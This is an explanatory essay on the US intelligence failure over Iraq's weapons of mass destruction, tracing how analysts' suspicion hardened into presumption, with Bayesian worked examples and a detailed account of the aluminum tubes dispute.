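# The Iraq weapons intelligence failure: how suspicion turned ambiguous evidence into confident error

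## What US intelligence said about Iraq's weapons, and what was found

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told the president and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Teams that then searched the country found no stockpiles or active programs for any of these weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The presidential WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments.

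The commission's members thought the analysts had told the president what they believed, and did not think anyone had lied. In the report's Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, they accepted that the record of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, justified suspicion, and that only a handful of his closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt weapons work. But they thought the agencies should have come much closer to the truth and been more candid about how little they knew.

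### From the Gulf War to the invasion

Iraq began a uranium enrichment program soon after it went to war with Iran in 1980, and it used chemical weapons in that war. Enrichment raises uranium's share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, until the uranium can be used in a bomb. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out in the Gulf War early in 1991. The UN Security Council then required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with missiles with a range over 150 kilometers, and kept economic sanctions on the country in the meantime. A new UN body, UNSCOM, inspected the biological, chemical and missile programs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear program.

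The inspectors and the agencies soon learned that Iraq's nuclear program had been far larger than any intelligence service had thought. When the IAEA confronted Baghdad with enrichment components in the early summer of 1991, Iraq admitted to a large enrichment program but still hid the extent of its work on centrifuges, the machines that separate uranium isotopes. Investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons around mid-1991.

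Iraq made a second round of disclosures in 1995. UNSCOM presented evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use, and in August Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected. Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents and admitted that before the Gulf War it had made 30,165 liters of biological agent and loaded some of it into bombs and missile warheads, and that its work on the nerve agent VX had gone further than it had declared.

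The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 after Saddam had blocked their work. For almost four years, the only inspections there were the IAEA's yearly checks on a declared stock of uranium. During that time, reports reached US agencies from an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who described mobile plants for making biological agent and later proved to be a fabricator. The agencies also learned that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminum tubes. Most agencies took these for centrifuge parts, although they matched the casings of an Iraqi artillery rocket.

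Inspectors returned in November 2002, with UNMOVIC in UNSCOM's place, and found no evidence of active weapons programs. The invasion followed in March 2003.

### The October 2002 estimate and the agencies behind it

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint written judgment on a question of national security. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how one is produced. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, a small body that works across the agencies, manages the drafting. Specialists from each agency comment on the draft and debate it in meetings, and an agency that fails to persuade the others may add a dissent to the text. The heads of the agencies then approve the estimate in a board chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence.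 In 2002 the Director was George Tenet, who also ran the CIA. The estimate is formally the Director's own, and the other agency heads can dissent from it but cannot outvote him.

In September 2002, as lawmakers debated military action, four Democratic senators on the Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq. The committee noted in its chapter on *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* that the agencies had never written an NIE devoted to Iraq's WMD programs. Their last comprehensive joint assessment dated from December 2000. They finished the new estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), on October 1, in under three weeks. Tenet published an unclassified paper with similar judgments three days later, and the White House released excerpts of the classified text in July 2003.

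Four agencies account for most of the argument over its contents:

- The CIA runs human sources abroad and analyzes intelligence of every kind, chiefly for the White House.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) does similar work for the secretary of defense. Its human-intelligence service distributed Curveball's reports.
- The Department of Energy (DOE) oversees the national laboratories and has the government's deepest expertise on nuclear matters.
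- The Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) is the State Department's own analytic office.

The CIA and DIA considered the tubes compelling evidence of a revived enrichment program, and the agencies that handled intercepted communications and satellite imagery agreed. DOE and INR thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. DOE still agreed with the majority that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program, which the NIE called "reconstitution", but it relied on other signs: attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, efforts to reassemble the old scientific staff, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

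That left INR alone in rejecting the nuclear conclusion. INR believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was pursuing "at least a limited effort" to maintain and acquire the relevant capabilities, but it found the evidence for a comprehensive program inadequate and declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The Air Force's intelligence director dissented on drones. The key judgments, the summary at the front of the NIE, include no dissent on biological or chemical weapons.

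### The claims against the findings

The secretary of defense and Tenet commissioned the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), a US-led team, to search for the weapons. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, as Charles Duelfer recounts in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, took over the group early in 2004 from David Kay, who had reported the previous October that he had found remnants of programs but no weapons. After the first phase of the war, the group could go anywhere it wished in occupied Iraq, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization.

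The table pairs the main claims in the NIE's key judgments with the ISG's conclusions, as the WMD Commission summarized them. The agencies gave confidence levels only for selected judgments, so some rows have none.

| Subject | The agencies' judgment, October 2002 | Stated confidence | The ISG's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had no weapon but was rebuilding its program, and was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 (INR dissented) | Moderate | Iraq did not try to rebuild after 1991, and its ability to do so decayed. Rocket production best explains the tubes |
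| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile production plants, and most parts of its program were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War | High | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992. No evidence of mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons, had resumed production, and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agent | High that it had weapons; "probably" for the amount | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991. No credible sign of later production |
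| Drones | Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended" to deliver biological agent (the Air Force dissented) | No separate level | The drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. No evidence of a biological mission |
| Short-range missiles | Iraq was deploying missiles able to exceed the 150-kilometer limit | High | Correct |
| Scud-type missiles | Iraq kept a hidden force of up to a few dozen | No separate level; an inference from gaps in Iraq's accounts | Iraq kept none after 1991 |

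The agencies had high confidence in the general judgment that Iraq was continuing, and in places expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. They had only moderate confidence in the specific claim that it had restarted its nuclear weapons program, and in their estimate of when it could have a bomb. They were right that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet, as one of the NIE's defenders stressed in a statement reproduced by the debate website ProCon, but this matters much less than their error about the program. They had low confidence in their forecasts of when Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share such weapons with al-Qaeda.

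The agencies did best on missiles. Iraq was developing and deploying two short-range types, the al-Samoud and the Ababil-100, that could fly beyond the UN limit. The Senate Intelligence Committee found most of the major key judgments overstated or unsupported, but it called the missile assessments reasonable. The claim that Iraq was hiding Scuds had a weaker basis, because the agencies inferred it from gaps in Iraq's records of its old missiles.

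The majority based its judgment about Iraq's drones mostly on history. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had planned to convert a MiG-21 jet into an unmanned aircraft for spraying biological agent, and analysts treated its later drones as successors to that project, by way of an intermediate model. Only one report from a human source tied the small drones to chemical or biological use. The warning that the drones might strike the American mainland depended on an Iraqi purchasing agent's order for mapping software of the United States. The agent said he had not meant to buy the maps, and a CIA analyst had begun to believe him by the time the agencies were finishing the NIE. Iraqi officials later told the ISG that the software had come in a package with autopilots, and the group accepted that the purchase was unintended.

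The ISG's negative findings are strong evidence against the large claims. Hundreds of tons of chemical agent, with the plants and crews to make it, would be hard to miss in some sixteen months of searching with free access, and the only chemical munitions the group recovered dated from before the Gulf War. But the search was incomplete. Of the eleven sites that analysts had linked to suspected movements of chemical weapons, the group inspected in depth only the two with the strongest prewar indicators. It interviewed 30 of about 60 key chemical weapons scientists, and all 30 denied any such work since 1990. It also could not account for several hundred old munitions. The group could more easily have missed a small research effort than an arsenal, and it did find small covert laboratories that had studied chemicals and poisons, mainly for Iraq's intelligence service.

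The ISG also concluded that Saddam never gave up his intention to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended and conditions looked favorable, and it saw signs that he remained interested in a nuclear program on the same terms. In the late 1990s he raised salaries in the organizations that employed his former nuclear scientists, and improvements to the chemical industry would have made it easier to produce chemical weapons had he ordered it. The group found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons program after 1996. Its conclusion about chemical weapons drew on what it called a "fragmentary and circumstantial body of evidence", so its finding about intentions is less certain than its finding about stocks. The finding about intentions partly supports the agencies, which had all assumed that Saddam still wanted such weapons, but it does little to support the NIE's main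 claims, which concerned weapons and programs in existence in 2002. Former senior officials told the ISG that Iraq could not have restarted its nuclear program that year even if ordered to.

### Two American reviews

Most of what the public knows about how the agencies went wrong comes from two official reviews. (Britain held its own inquiries into the parallel British assessments.) The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence started first, in June 2003, under its Republican chairman, Pat Roberts of Kansas, and its Democratic vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV of West Virginia. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people and read about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reports at the outset, then more than 30,000 others that they had to request. The committee approved its findings unanimously, according to *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004), a statement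 from Senator Ron Wyden's office. In July 2004 it published them in a 511-page report, called the Senate report here, with some passages blacked out.

The White House refused to give the Senate committee the President's Daily Briefs, the short intelligence articles that the president receives each morning, so the senators could not fully determine what he had been reading. Because the ISG was still at work, the committee left open whether the judgments were accurate. It asked whether the evidence available at the time supported them, and its staff tried to review the prewar record before considering postwar discoveries. The report's criticisms therefore do not depend on what was found after the war.

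The WMD Commission reported on March 31, 2005, when it could compare the agencies' prewar judgments with the ISG's conclusions. President George W. Bush had created it by executive order and named Silberman, a federal appeals judge, and Robb, a former Democratic senator from Virginia, as co-chairs. The agencies gave it every document they had used to reach their judgments, including the Daily Brief articles on Iraq's weapons that the Senate had not seen. The members found those articles worse than the NIE in one respect, because their headlines left no room for doubt and a series of items from one source could look like confirmation.

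The commission was not authorized, however, to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, including whether the president and his officials described it fairly to the public. It could ask whether anyone had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, and like the Senate Intelligence Committee, it reported no evidence of that. The Senate committee had postponed the question of how fairly officials described the intelligence to a second phase. It compared prewar assessments with postwar findings in *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), but did not finish the part on officials' speeches until June 2008. Crail (2008) reported in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the committee had concluded that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's specific claims about Iraq's weapons.

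## How a reasonable suspicion became a presumption

When analysts judged Iraq's weapons programs after the inspectors left in 1998, they had little current information, so they started from the country's history. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden weapons programs before and after the Gulf War, and had never accounted for all the stocks it had declared. The analysts inferred that Iraq probably still had chemical and biological weapons, wanted to increase its capacity to make and deliver them, and was still trying to rebuild its nuclear program. In *Case Study*, the WMD Commission called this hypothesis "not unreasonable" but criticized how it "hardened into a presumption" over time. Analysts came to hold it so firmly that they accepted weak evidence for it and required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

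Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied about them, and a government that has done so is more likely than most to keep some. The gaps in Iraq's accounts were weaker evidence, because a government that had destroyed its weapons without proper records would fail an audit, as would one that had kept them. Iraq had no records of the stocks it destroyed in 1991, according to *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, an academic study of how US agencies missed the end of Iraq's nuclear program. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought analysts could reasonably have concluded that Iraq might have kept some old material. They did not have enough information to state that it "has" weapons, and most of what they knew about the programs dated from before 1991.

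### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990 US agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. The program came to light only after the coalition bombed Tarmiya, a site north of Baghdad, in the 1991 war. Inspectors then learned that Iraq had been pursuing three methods of enriching uranium. One was electromagnetic separation, a slow, laborious process used in the Manhattan Project. The nuclear powers had abandoned it, and US intelligence had never considered that Iraq might use it. The IAEA found that Iraq had aimed to have its first weapon in 1991. Iraq might well have missed that date, but the agencies' estimate was still off by years.

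U.S. intelligence analysts had also underestimated Iraq's biological program. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to making thirty times that amount.

These errors influenced the agencies' judgments for the next decade. The introduction to the 2002 NIE said that limited information had led the agencies to underestimate Saddam's capabilities before the Gulf War. The National Intelligence Council later observed that analysts had begun to fear in 2002 that Iraq would catch them out again, as it had in 1991. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought that the failure to detect the September 11 plot, and the criticism that the agencies had not "connected the dots", had probably strengthened the bias.

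Analysts rightly concluded from 1991 that Iraq could hide a large program from satellites and distant sources. The discovery was much weaker evidence about whether Iraq had such a program ten years later. By then bombing and inspections had destroyed the main facilities, sanctions had restricted imports, and the IAEA had spent years inside the country. Suspicion was easier to justify for biological weapons, which Iraq admitted making only after UNSCOM had been at work for about four years. An analyst in 1998 could fairly doubt that the inspectors had found everything.

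The fear of another underestimate also made it easier to confuse how likely a threat was with how much harm it could do. A 20% chance that a hostile government is secretly building a nuclear weapon may justify urgent action, and analysts would be right to warn of it. But the president still needs to know that the probability is 20% when he decides how to respond.

### How the wording changed

The agencies worded their suspicions with some care for most of the 1990s. The table gives their main judgments at each stage, as the commission quoted or summarized them in *Case Study*.

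| Period | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 1995 | Determined to rebuild in secret, but had not begun | Little new information until Iraq's disclosures of 1995 | Could make agent within weeks of a decision |
| 1997 to 1998 | No firm evidence that rebuilding had begun | Still hiding parts of its program, but likely to wait for an end to sanctions or fewer inspectors before making agent | Could start limited production within weeks of the end of sanctions and intrusive inspections; nothing to confirm current production |
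| 1999 | No specific evidence, but more opportunity without inspectors | "Revitalizing" its program and probably still working to develop and produce agent | Held 10 to 100 metric tons of agent and could make 200 more |
| 2000 to 2001 | No major steps toward rebuilding (December 2000) | One source suggested production, which the agencies could not confirm (December 2000); the CIA judged that it was continuing (October 2001) | No evidence of large-scale production |
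| October 2002 | Rebuilding | Has weapons | Has weapons, probably 100 to 500 metric tons, and has resumed production |

In October 1997, before suspicion had become a presumption, the agencies believed that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb once it began in earnest. Their joint committee on nuclear intelligence reported "no firm evidence that reconstitution had begun", but six years after the war it could not say whether the five to seven years had started. By 1998, some human sources were reporting low-level theoretical research, while others said that all nuclear work had stopped. The agencies acknowledged that their picture was incomplete.

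When the inspectors left, the agencies lost much of the information they had relied on. One senior policymaker told the commission that after 1998 they were "running on fumes", with inference and assumption in place of hard data. This loss should have made analysts less certain, but many treated the inspectors' absence as a reason to believe that Iraq had restarted its programs, because it now had the opportunity and they already assumed it had the desire. The Senate Intelligence Committee described this expectation as "a hypothesis in search of evidence".

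The shift in the burden of proof is clear in the CIA's unclassified reports to Congress. In its report on the first half of 1999, the agency said it had no direct evidence that Iraq had been rebuilding its weapons programs since the inspectors left, but that, given Iraq's past behavior, such activity "must be regarded as likely". That same year, a UN panel of former inspectors and other experts reported that the IAEA had found no indication that Iraq had nuclear weapons, meaningful amounts of weapons-usable material, or any remaining capacity to produce it. The panel's findings covered only the period up to December 1998, so they could not rule out later activity. Even so, the CIA should have started from the fact that inspectors had dismantled the nuclear program. According to *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, the CIA's reports to Congress did not mention this and concentrated on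 the small part of the program that remained unexplained.

The study attributes this silence to politics. Successive administrations had cast Saddam as a leading enemy and wanted him gone, which left the agencies unable or unwilling to recognize that inspections had worked. The study offers this as a hypothesis because many of the records are still secret, and it assumes that the classified reports reached much the same judgments as the public ones. That assumption is weakened by the joint nuclear assessments the commission quoted, which were more guarded than the reports to Congress. As late as December 2000, the agencies still judged that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps toward rebuilding its nuclear program.

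The largest changes in the estimates came after new reports. Curveball's account of mobile plants, which began to arrive in 2000, was the main reason that analysts went from judging that Iraq "could have" biological weapons to judging that it "has" them. The discovery in 2001 that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes did the same for the nuclear judgment, and satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots in 2002 did it for chemical production. So the presumption raised the estimates indirectly, by lowering the standard that a report had to meet before analysts would accept it.

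The agencies also raised their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile. In 1999 they had put it at 10 to 100 metric tons, largely because of gaps in Iraq's records, and had said that Iraq could make another 200 tons from unaccounted-for ingredients. In 2002 they drew on those figures to set the low end of their new range at 100 tons, the top of the old one, partly because of what Iraq might be able to produce. The drafters admitted in the NIE that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

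### What an empty search should do to a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with how probable it would be if the belief were false.

In an example with invented numbers, an analyst is 80% sure that a country has a secret weapons program, and inspectors search it and find nothing. She thinks the search would find nothing 30% of the time if there were a program, and 95% of the time if there were none. In the other 5% of cases without a program, the inspectors would find something innocent that looked suspicious.

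Imagine 100 countries like this one. Eighty have a program, and inspectors find nothing in 24 of them. Twenty have no program, and inspectors find nothing in 19. The analyst's country is now one of 43 where the search came up empty, and 24 of the 43 have a program, so her belief should fall from 80% to about 56%. As a formula:

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.43 ≈ 0.56

Now suppose she thinks the country is so good at hiding things that a search would miss a real program 90% of the time. Inspectors would find nothing in 72 of the 80 countries with a program and in the same 19 without one. Her belief falls only to 72 out of 91, or about 79%, because she expected the search to find nothing either way.

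Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. In the first case, an empty search is fairly diagnostic because it is about three times as likely without a program as with one. In the second case, it is hardly diagnostic because its probability is 95% without a program and 90% with one.

Assuming that weapons programs are very well hidden also makes a suspicious find weaker evidence that one exists. Inspectors who miss 90% of real programs make few genuine discoveries, so a larger share of their apparent discoveries are false alarms.

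| Chance of missing a real program | Belief after an empty search | Belief after a suspicious find |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 79% | 89% |

The agencies did not treat satellite imagery consistently. The commission concluded that satellites are of limited use for judging chemical and biological programs, because the plants look much like ordinary industry. Analysts therefore had as much reason to be cautious about an image that seemed to show a weapons plant as about a satellite's failure to find one. But the agencies relied mainly on images for their claim that Iraq had resumed chemical weapons production.

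Repeated searches can still lower the analyst's belief. If three independent searches found nothing, it would fall to about 11% with the 30% miss rate. With the 90% rate it would fall only to 77%, and to about 61% after ten searches. Real searches are seldom independent, since one good hiding method may defeat all of them, so repetition provides less evidence than this arithmetic suggests. It still provides some, unless she has assumed that the hiding method always works.

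### A belief that no result could lower

In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote of Iraq's supposed mobile biological plants that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The commission commented in *Case Study* that the analysts seemed never to have considered that the searches might have failed because there was nothing to find.

An empty search can leave a belief almost unchanged, as in the example with excellent concealment, but it cannot strengthen the belief if finding something would strengthen it too. The analyst's 80% before the search has to equal the average of the two beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by the probability of each result. With the 30% miss rate, there is a 43% chance that the search finds nothing and her belief falls to 56%, and a 57% chance that it finds something and her belief rises to 98%, which average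 to 80%. If both results would take her above 80%, she should have been more than 80% sure before the search.

An empty search is evidence for a weapons program only if it is more likely with a program than without one. That could happen if a government with something to hide cleaned its sites so thoroughly that inspectors found less there than at ordinary factories. Suppose inspectors would find nothing in 98% of countries with a program and 95% of countries without one. An empty search would then raise an analyst's belief in a program from 80% to 80.5%, but a suspicious find would lower it to about 62%. Analysts of Iraq instead counted both empty searches and suspicious finds as evidence of weapons.

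Analysts treated other failures to find weapons as they had treated UNSCOM's. One human source reported that Iraq was filling biological warheads at a transportable facility near Baghdad. When analysts could not find the facility in satellite images of the site, they assumed that Iraq was hiding the work from the satellites. In the dispute over the aluminum tubes, some dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story". The commission concluded that analysts had built a theory about the tubes that "almost could not be disproved", because they took both confirming and contradictory facts as support for it.

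James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School worked with the political scientist Robert Jervis on a study of why the Iraq estimate failed. In an interview for Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs*, he explained why the theory had seemed so convincing. Obstructing the inspectors was doing Saddam serious political harm, and analysts thought no rational leader would accept that unless he had weapons to hide. This made so much sense to them that they lost sight of the alternatives, and "no one stepped back" to notice that the theory could no longer be disconfirmed. Obstruction was some evidence of weapons, because a government that has them is more likely to obstruct, but how much more likely depends on what other reasons a government has to obstruct. In a January 2006 CIA review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), officials blamed "analyst liabilities" such as the failure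 to look at Iraq's behavior from the Iraqi side.

### Discounting for deception

Iraq did lie to inspectors, and a good analyst had to allow for denial and deception, a state's efforts to hide its activities and mislead foreign intelligence. An analyst can estimate a search's chance of missing a weapons program from evidence that does not depend on that search, such as past misses, the inspectors' access, and the size of what they are looking for. She should keep the same estimate whatever the search finds. If she raises it only after the search finds nothing, she is using her belief in the program to protect that belief.

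The Senate Intelligence Committee found circular reasoning in the NIE. Reports showed that Iraq was hiding some things, but not what it was hiding or why. The agencies had no clear evidence that Iraq had active weapons programs or that it was working vigorously to hide them. They assumed both, and used each assumption to explain the lack of evidence for the other. Even where the NIE's drafters admitted gaps in their knowledge, they sometimes suggested that Iraq's programs were larger than they could see, without explaining that the programs might be dormant.

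The agencies could test their judgments directly when inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Inspectors found no evidence of weapons work at a serum and vaccine institute at Amiriyah, which the agencies had identified in the NIE as a plant for making biological agent. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience with Iraqi deception. The result should have lowered their confidence at least a little, because they had named the site in advance, although inspectors can miss things and one clean visit to a single plant would not have settled much. Many analysts did not regard the inspectors' results as significant.

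Analysts also judged human sources by whether their accounts fitted the hypothesis that Iraq had banned weapons. Several sources said before the war that Iraq had none left, and one explained that Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers tended to treat such statements as disinformation, with some reason, because Iraq had been feeding US intelligence false information since at least the early 1990s. But the Senate committee found that analysts and collectors assumed that people who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant, and valued those who reported them. Collectors were told to find out how much Iraq was making and where it was hiding the stocks, which presupposed that the weapons existed.

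Hussein Kamil, the defector who had run Iraq's military industries, disclosed information about Iraq's past work on the nerve agent VX, and analysts took it very seriously. According to *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, he also told his UN and CIA debriefers that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the CIA left this out of its reports to Congress. No one could verify his claim, so it did not prove that the weapons were gone, but it was relevant evidence from someone who had been in a position to know.

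Much of the evidence that analysts did accept barely helped to distinguish weapons work from ordinary activity. Iraq bought dual-use goods, which have both a prohibited use and a civilian or conventional military one, through front companies and in breach of sanctions. Analysts asked why it would hide its purchases if they were legitimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out that Iraq typically bought ordinary goods the same way. Iraq had reasons to do this, since the UN approved purchases slowly and often refused items with a possible weapons use, and secret deals gave Iraqi managers a chance to profit. If, to invent numbers again, Iraq used front companies for 90% of its weapons purchases and 80% of its ordinary ones, learning that it had used one for a particular purchase would raise an analyst's belief that the goods were for weapons from 80% to about 82%.

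Analysts also saw any activity by the scientists and officials who had worked on the old programs as suspect, but Iraq had spent heavily on training these people and had reason to employ them on something else once the programs closed. The committee agreed that the agencies should have watched them, but objected that analysts had not seriously considered the innocent explanation. Without doing so, analysts could not tell how much the scientists' new jobs should count as evidence of a weapons program.

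## The aluminum tubes: technical evidence that fitted two explanations

The aluminum tubes were physical evidence that analysts could measure and test. In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength alloy, and they obtained samples after Jordan seized a shipment that summer. In *Case Study*, the WMD Commission called the dispute over whether the tubes were for centrifuges or rockets largely technical, with critical facts that were "known or knowable". It concluded that an even-handed assessment would have favored rockets.

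*Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) traces the order from Baghdad to a factory in southern China. In 2000 Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the arms industry, hired a Baghdad trader to buy 60,000 tubes at about $15 each. The trader used a company in Amman, which found a supplier online. The factory shipped about 2,000 tubes in May 2001, then stopped production at the Chinese government's request. Each tube was 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick, and was anodized, meaning it had an oxide coating to protect the aluminum from corrosion.

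Albright had worked with the IAEA's Iraq inspectors in the 1990s and publicly criticized the US government's claims about the tubes before the war. His account of the CIA's conduct relies heavily on officials he does not name, but the WMD Commission and the ISG later reached similar conclusions on the main technical points.

UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes without UN approval and monitoring, so the order was illegal whether they were for centrifuges or rockets. The buyers also lied about the tubes' purpose. The Amman company told its supplier that they would become flanges and pulleys for cars, and a Canadian firm sent a letter to support the story. Albright later telephoned the man who had signed the letter and found that he was the Amman company's owner. According to a book passage that gives the CIA's side, reproduced by National Review, Iraq's agent also claimed that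 the tubes were for race-car parts in Lebanon. These lies showed that the buyers had something to hide, but they would have needed to hide the order even if the tubes were for rockets.

### What a centrifuge needs from a tube

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. To enrich uranium in a centrifuge, engineers turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a rotor, a thin-walled, capped tube that spins at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through thousands of them.

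A centrifuge rotor enriches more uranium if it is longer and its wall moves faster. Diameter limits the length, because a rotor that is too long for its width bends as it speeds up, unless engineers build flexible joints into it. Albright estimated that a rotor 81 millimeters wide would have to be less than about 400 millimeters long, so Iraq would have had to cut the tubes. A thick wall does little to help a rotor survive high speeds, because the extra metal adds load as well as strength. It mainly adds weight, which strains the bearings and motor.

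The CIA compared the tubes with two old designs that used aluminum rotors. The American physicist Jesse Beams developed one in the 1940s, and Gernot Zippe helped develop the other in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. The table uses Albright's figures.

| Tube | Material | Diameter | Wall thickness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's order of 2000 | 7075-T6 aluminum | 81 mm (outer) | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
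| Iraq's rocket tubes from the 1980s | 7075 aluminum | 81 mm (outer) | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Beams-type rotor | Weaker aluminum alloy | 78 mm (inner) | 6.3 mm | 1,016 mm |
| Zippe-type rotors | Weaker aluminum alloy | 58 to 100 mm | 0.3 to about 1 mm | Under 500 mm for the widest |

### Who believed what

The CIA's case had some force. Iraq had worked on a Beams-type machine with aluminum walls more than 3 millimeters thick before it moved to better designs. CIA analysts also thought that an unclassified description of Zippe's machine allowed walls up to 2.8 millimeters thick. Iraq had built its better machines with extensive help from German engineers, and the analysts argued that without that help it would build whatever design it could manage. In November 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency (2001) assessed that rocket uses were "possible" but that the tubes' specifications were consistent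 with Iraq's earlier rotor designs.

DOE's centrifuge experts thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. They expected Iraq to return to the advanced design it had pursued with the Germans, and pointed out that Beams had never got his machine past the pilot stage. Albright adds that Iraq abandoned its own Beams-type machines in 1989 without putting uranium gas into them. INR accepted DOE's technical judgment. The IAEA's inspectors had seen thousands of identical tubes in Iraq in the 1990s and also doubted that the new ones were for centrifuges.

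The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center was the government's authority on conventional weapons such as rockets. In September 2002 its analysts judged that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings, which made the CIA more confident that they were centrifuge parts. The agencies that handled intercepts and imagery added to the majority on the CIA's side, but neither had special knowledge of rockets or centrifuges. Outside experts complained to Albright that agencies without centrifuge expertise far outnumbered those with it.

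The agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence had the expertise to examine the question, but an official told Albright that it never evaluated the tubes. Tenet learned of the long-running dispute only while the NIE was being drafted, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of Robert Jervis's book on intelligence failures.

### The match with Iraq's rockets

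In the 1980s Iraq bought the Medusa, an Italian rocket that helicopters fired at ground targets. Iraqi engineers took it apart, measured the pieces and built a ground-launched copy, the Nasser 81. Iraq imported 160,000 aluminum tubes for this program. DOE analysts noted in an intelligence report that it still had more than 65,000 of them in 1996, when it declared them to the UN and the IAEA. The tubes Iraq tried to buy in 2000 had the same length, diameter, wall thickness and alloy.

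If Iraq wanted more rockets, the tubes would almost certainly match the dimensions of its own rocket. It had no reason to choose those dimensions for centrifuges, unless it was disguising the order. The match was therefore the evidence that best distinguished the two explanations, and it strongly favored rockets.

NGIC's analysts thought the tubes' walls were too thick for a rocket, although the walls of the Nasser 81 rocket were exactly as thick. DOE had published the rocket's dimensions in August 2001, more than a year before NGIC gave its judgment. NGIC's two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had not known the dimensions, had not received DOE's reports and had no access to the IAEA's information. The commission thought they should have looked harder and agreed with the Senate Intelligence Committee that this was a "serious lapse".

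The CIA and DIA also thought the strength of the alloy, 7075-T6 aluminum, suggested centrifuges. But Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it in rockets, as did the United States in its Hydra 70. NGIC later conceded to the Senate committee that rockets of this type typically use the alloy. Since it would be unsurprising in an order for either centrifuges or rockets, it did not help to determine which the tubes were for.

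### Counting the centrifuges

The CIA asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, whether tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium. Oak Ridge concluded that they could, but inefficiently. Iraq's best pre-Gulf War prototype, which had a carbon-fiber rotor, could do four to five times as much enrichment as a centrifuge made from the tubes.

Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The CIA's estimate in the NIE was similar, at 25,000 machines for two bombs a year. But Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines. The 60,000 tubes in the first order would have made about 120,000 rotors if Iraq had cut each tube in two. A plant of the size the commission described could have produced 170 to 260 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for eight to ten bombs at 21 to 26 kilograms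 each. DOE pointed out that no country secretly pursuing nuclear weapons had ever run so many centrifuges.

Even these figures may have been too favorable to the CIA's reading, because some experts expected narrow rotors to leak more gas. Albright cites a calculation by E. von Halle, a retired enrichment expert from Oak Ridge, for a comparable machine. If each stage of the plant lost 0.1% of its gas, Iraq would have needed about 43,000 machines instead of 25,000.

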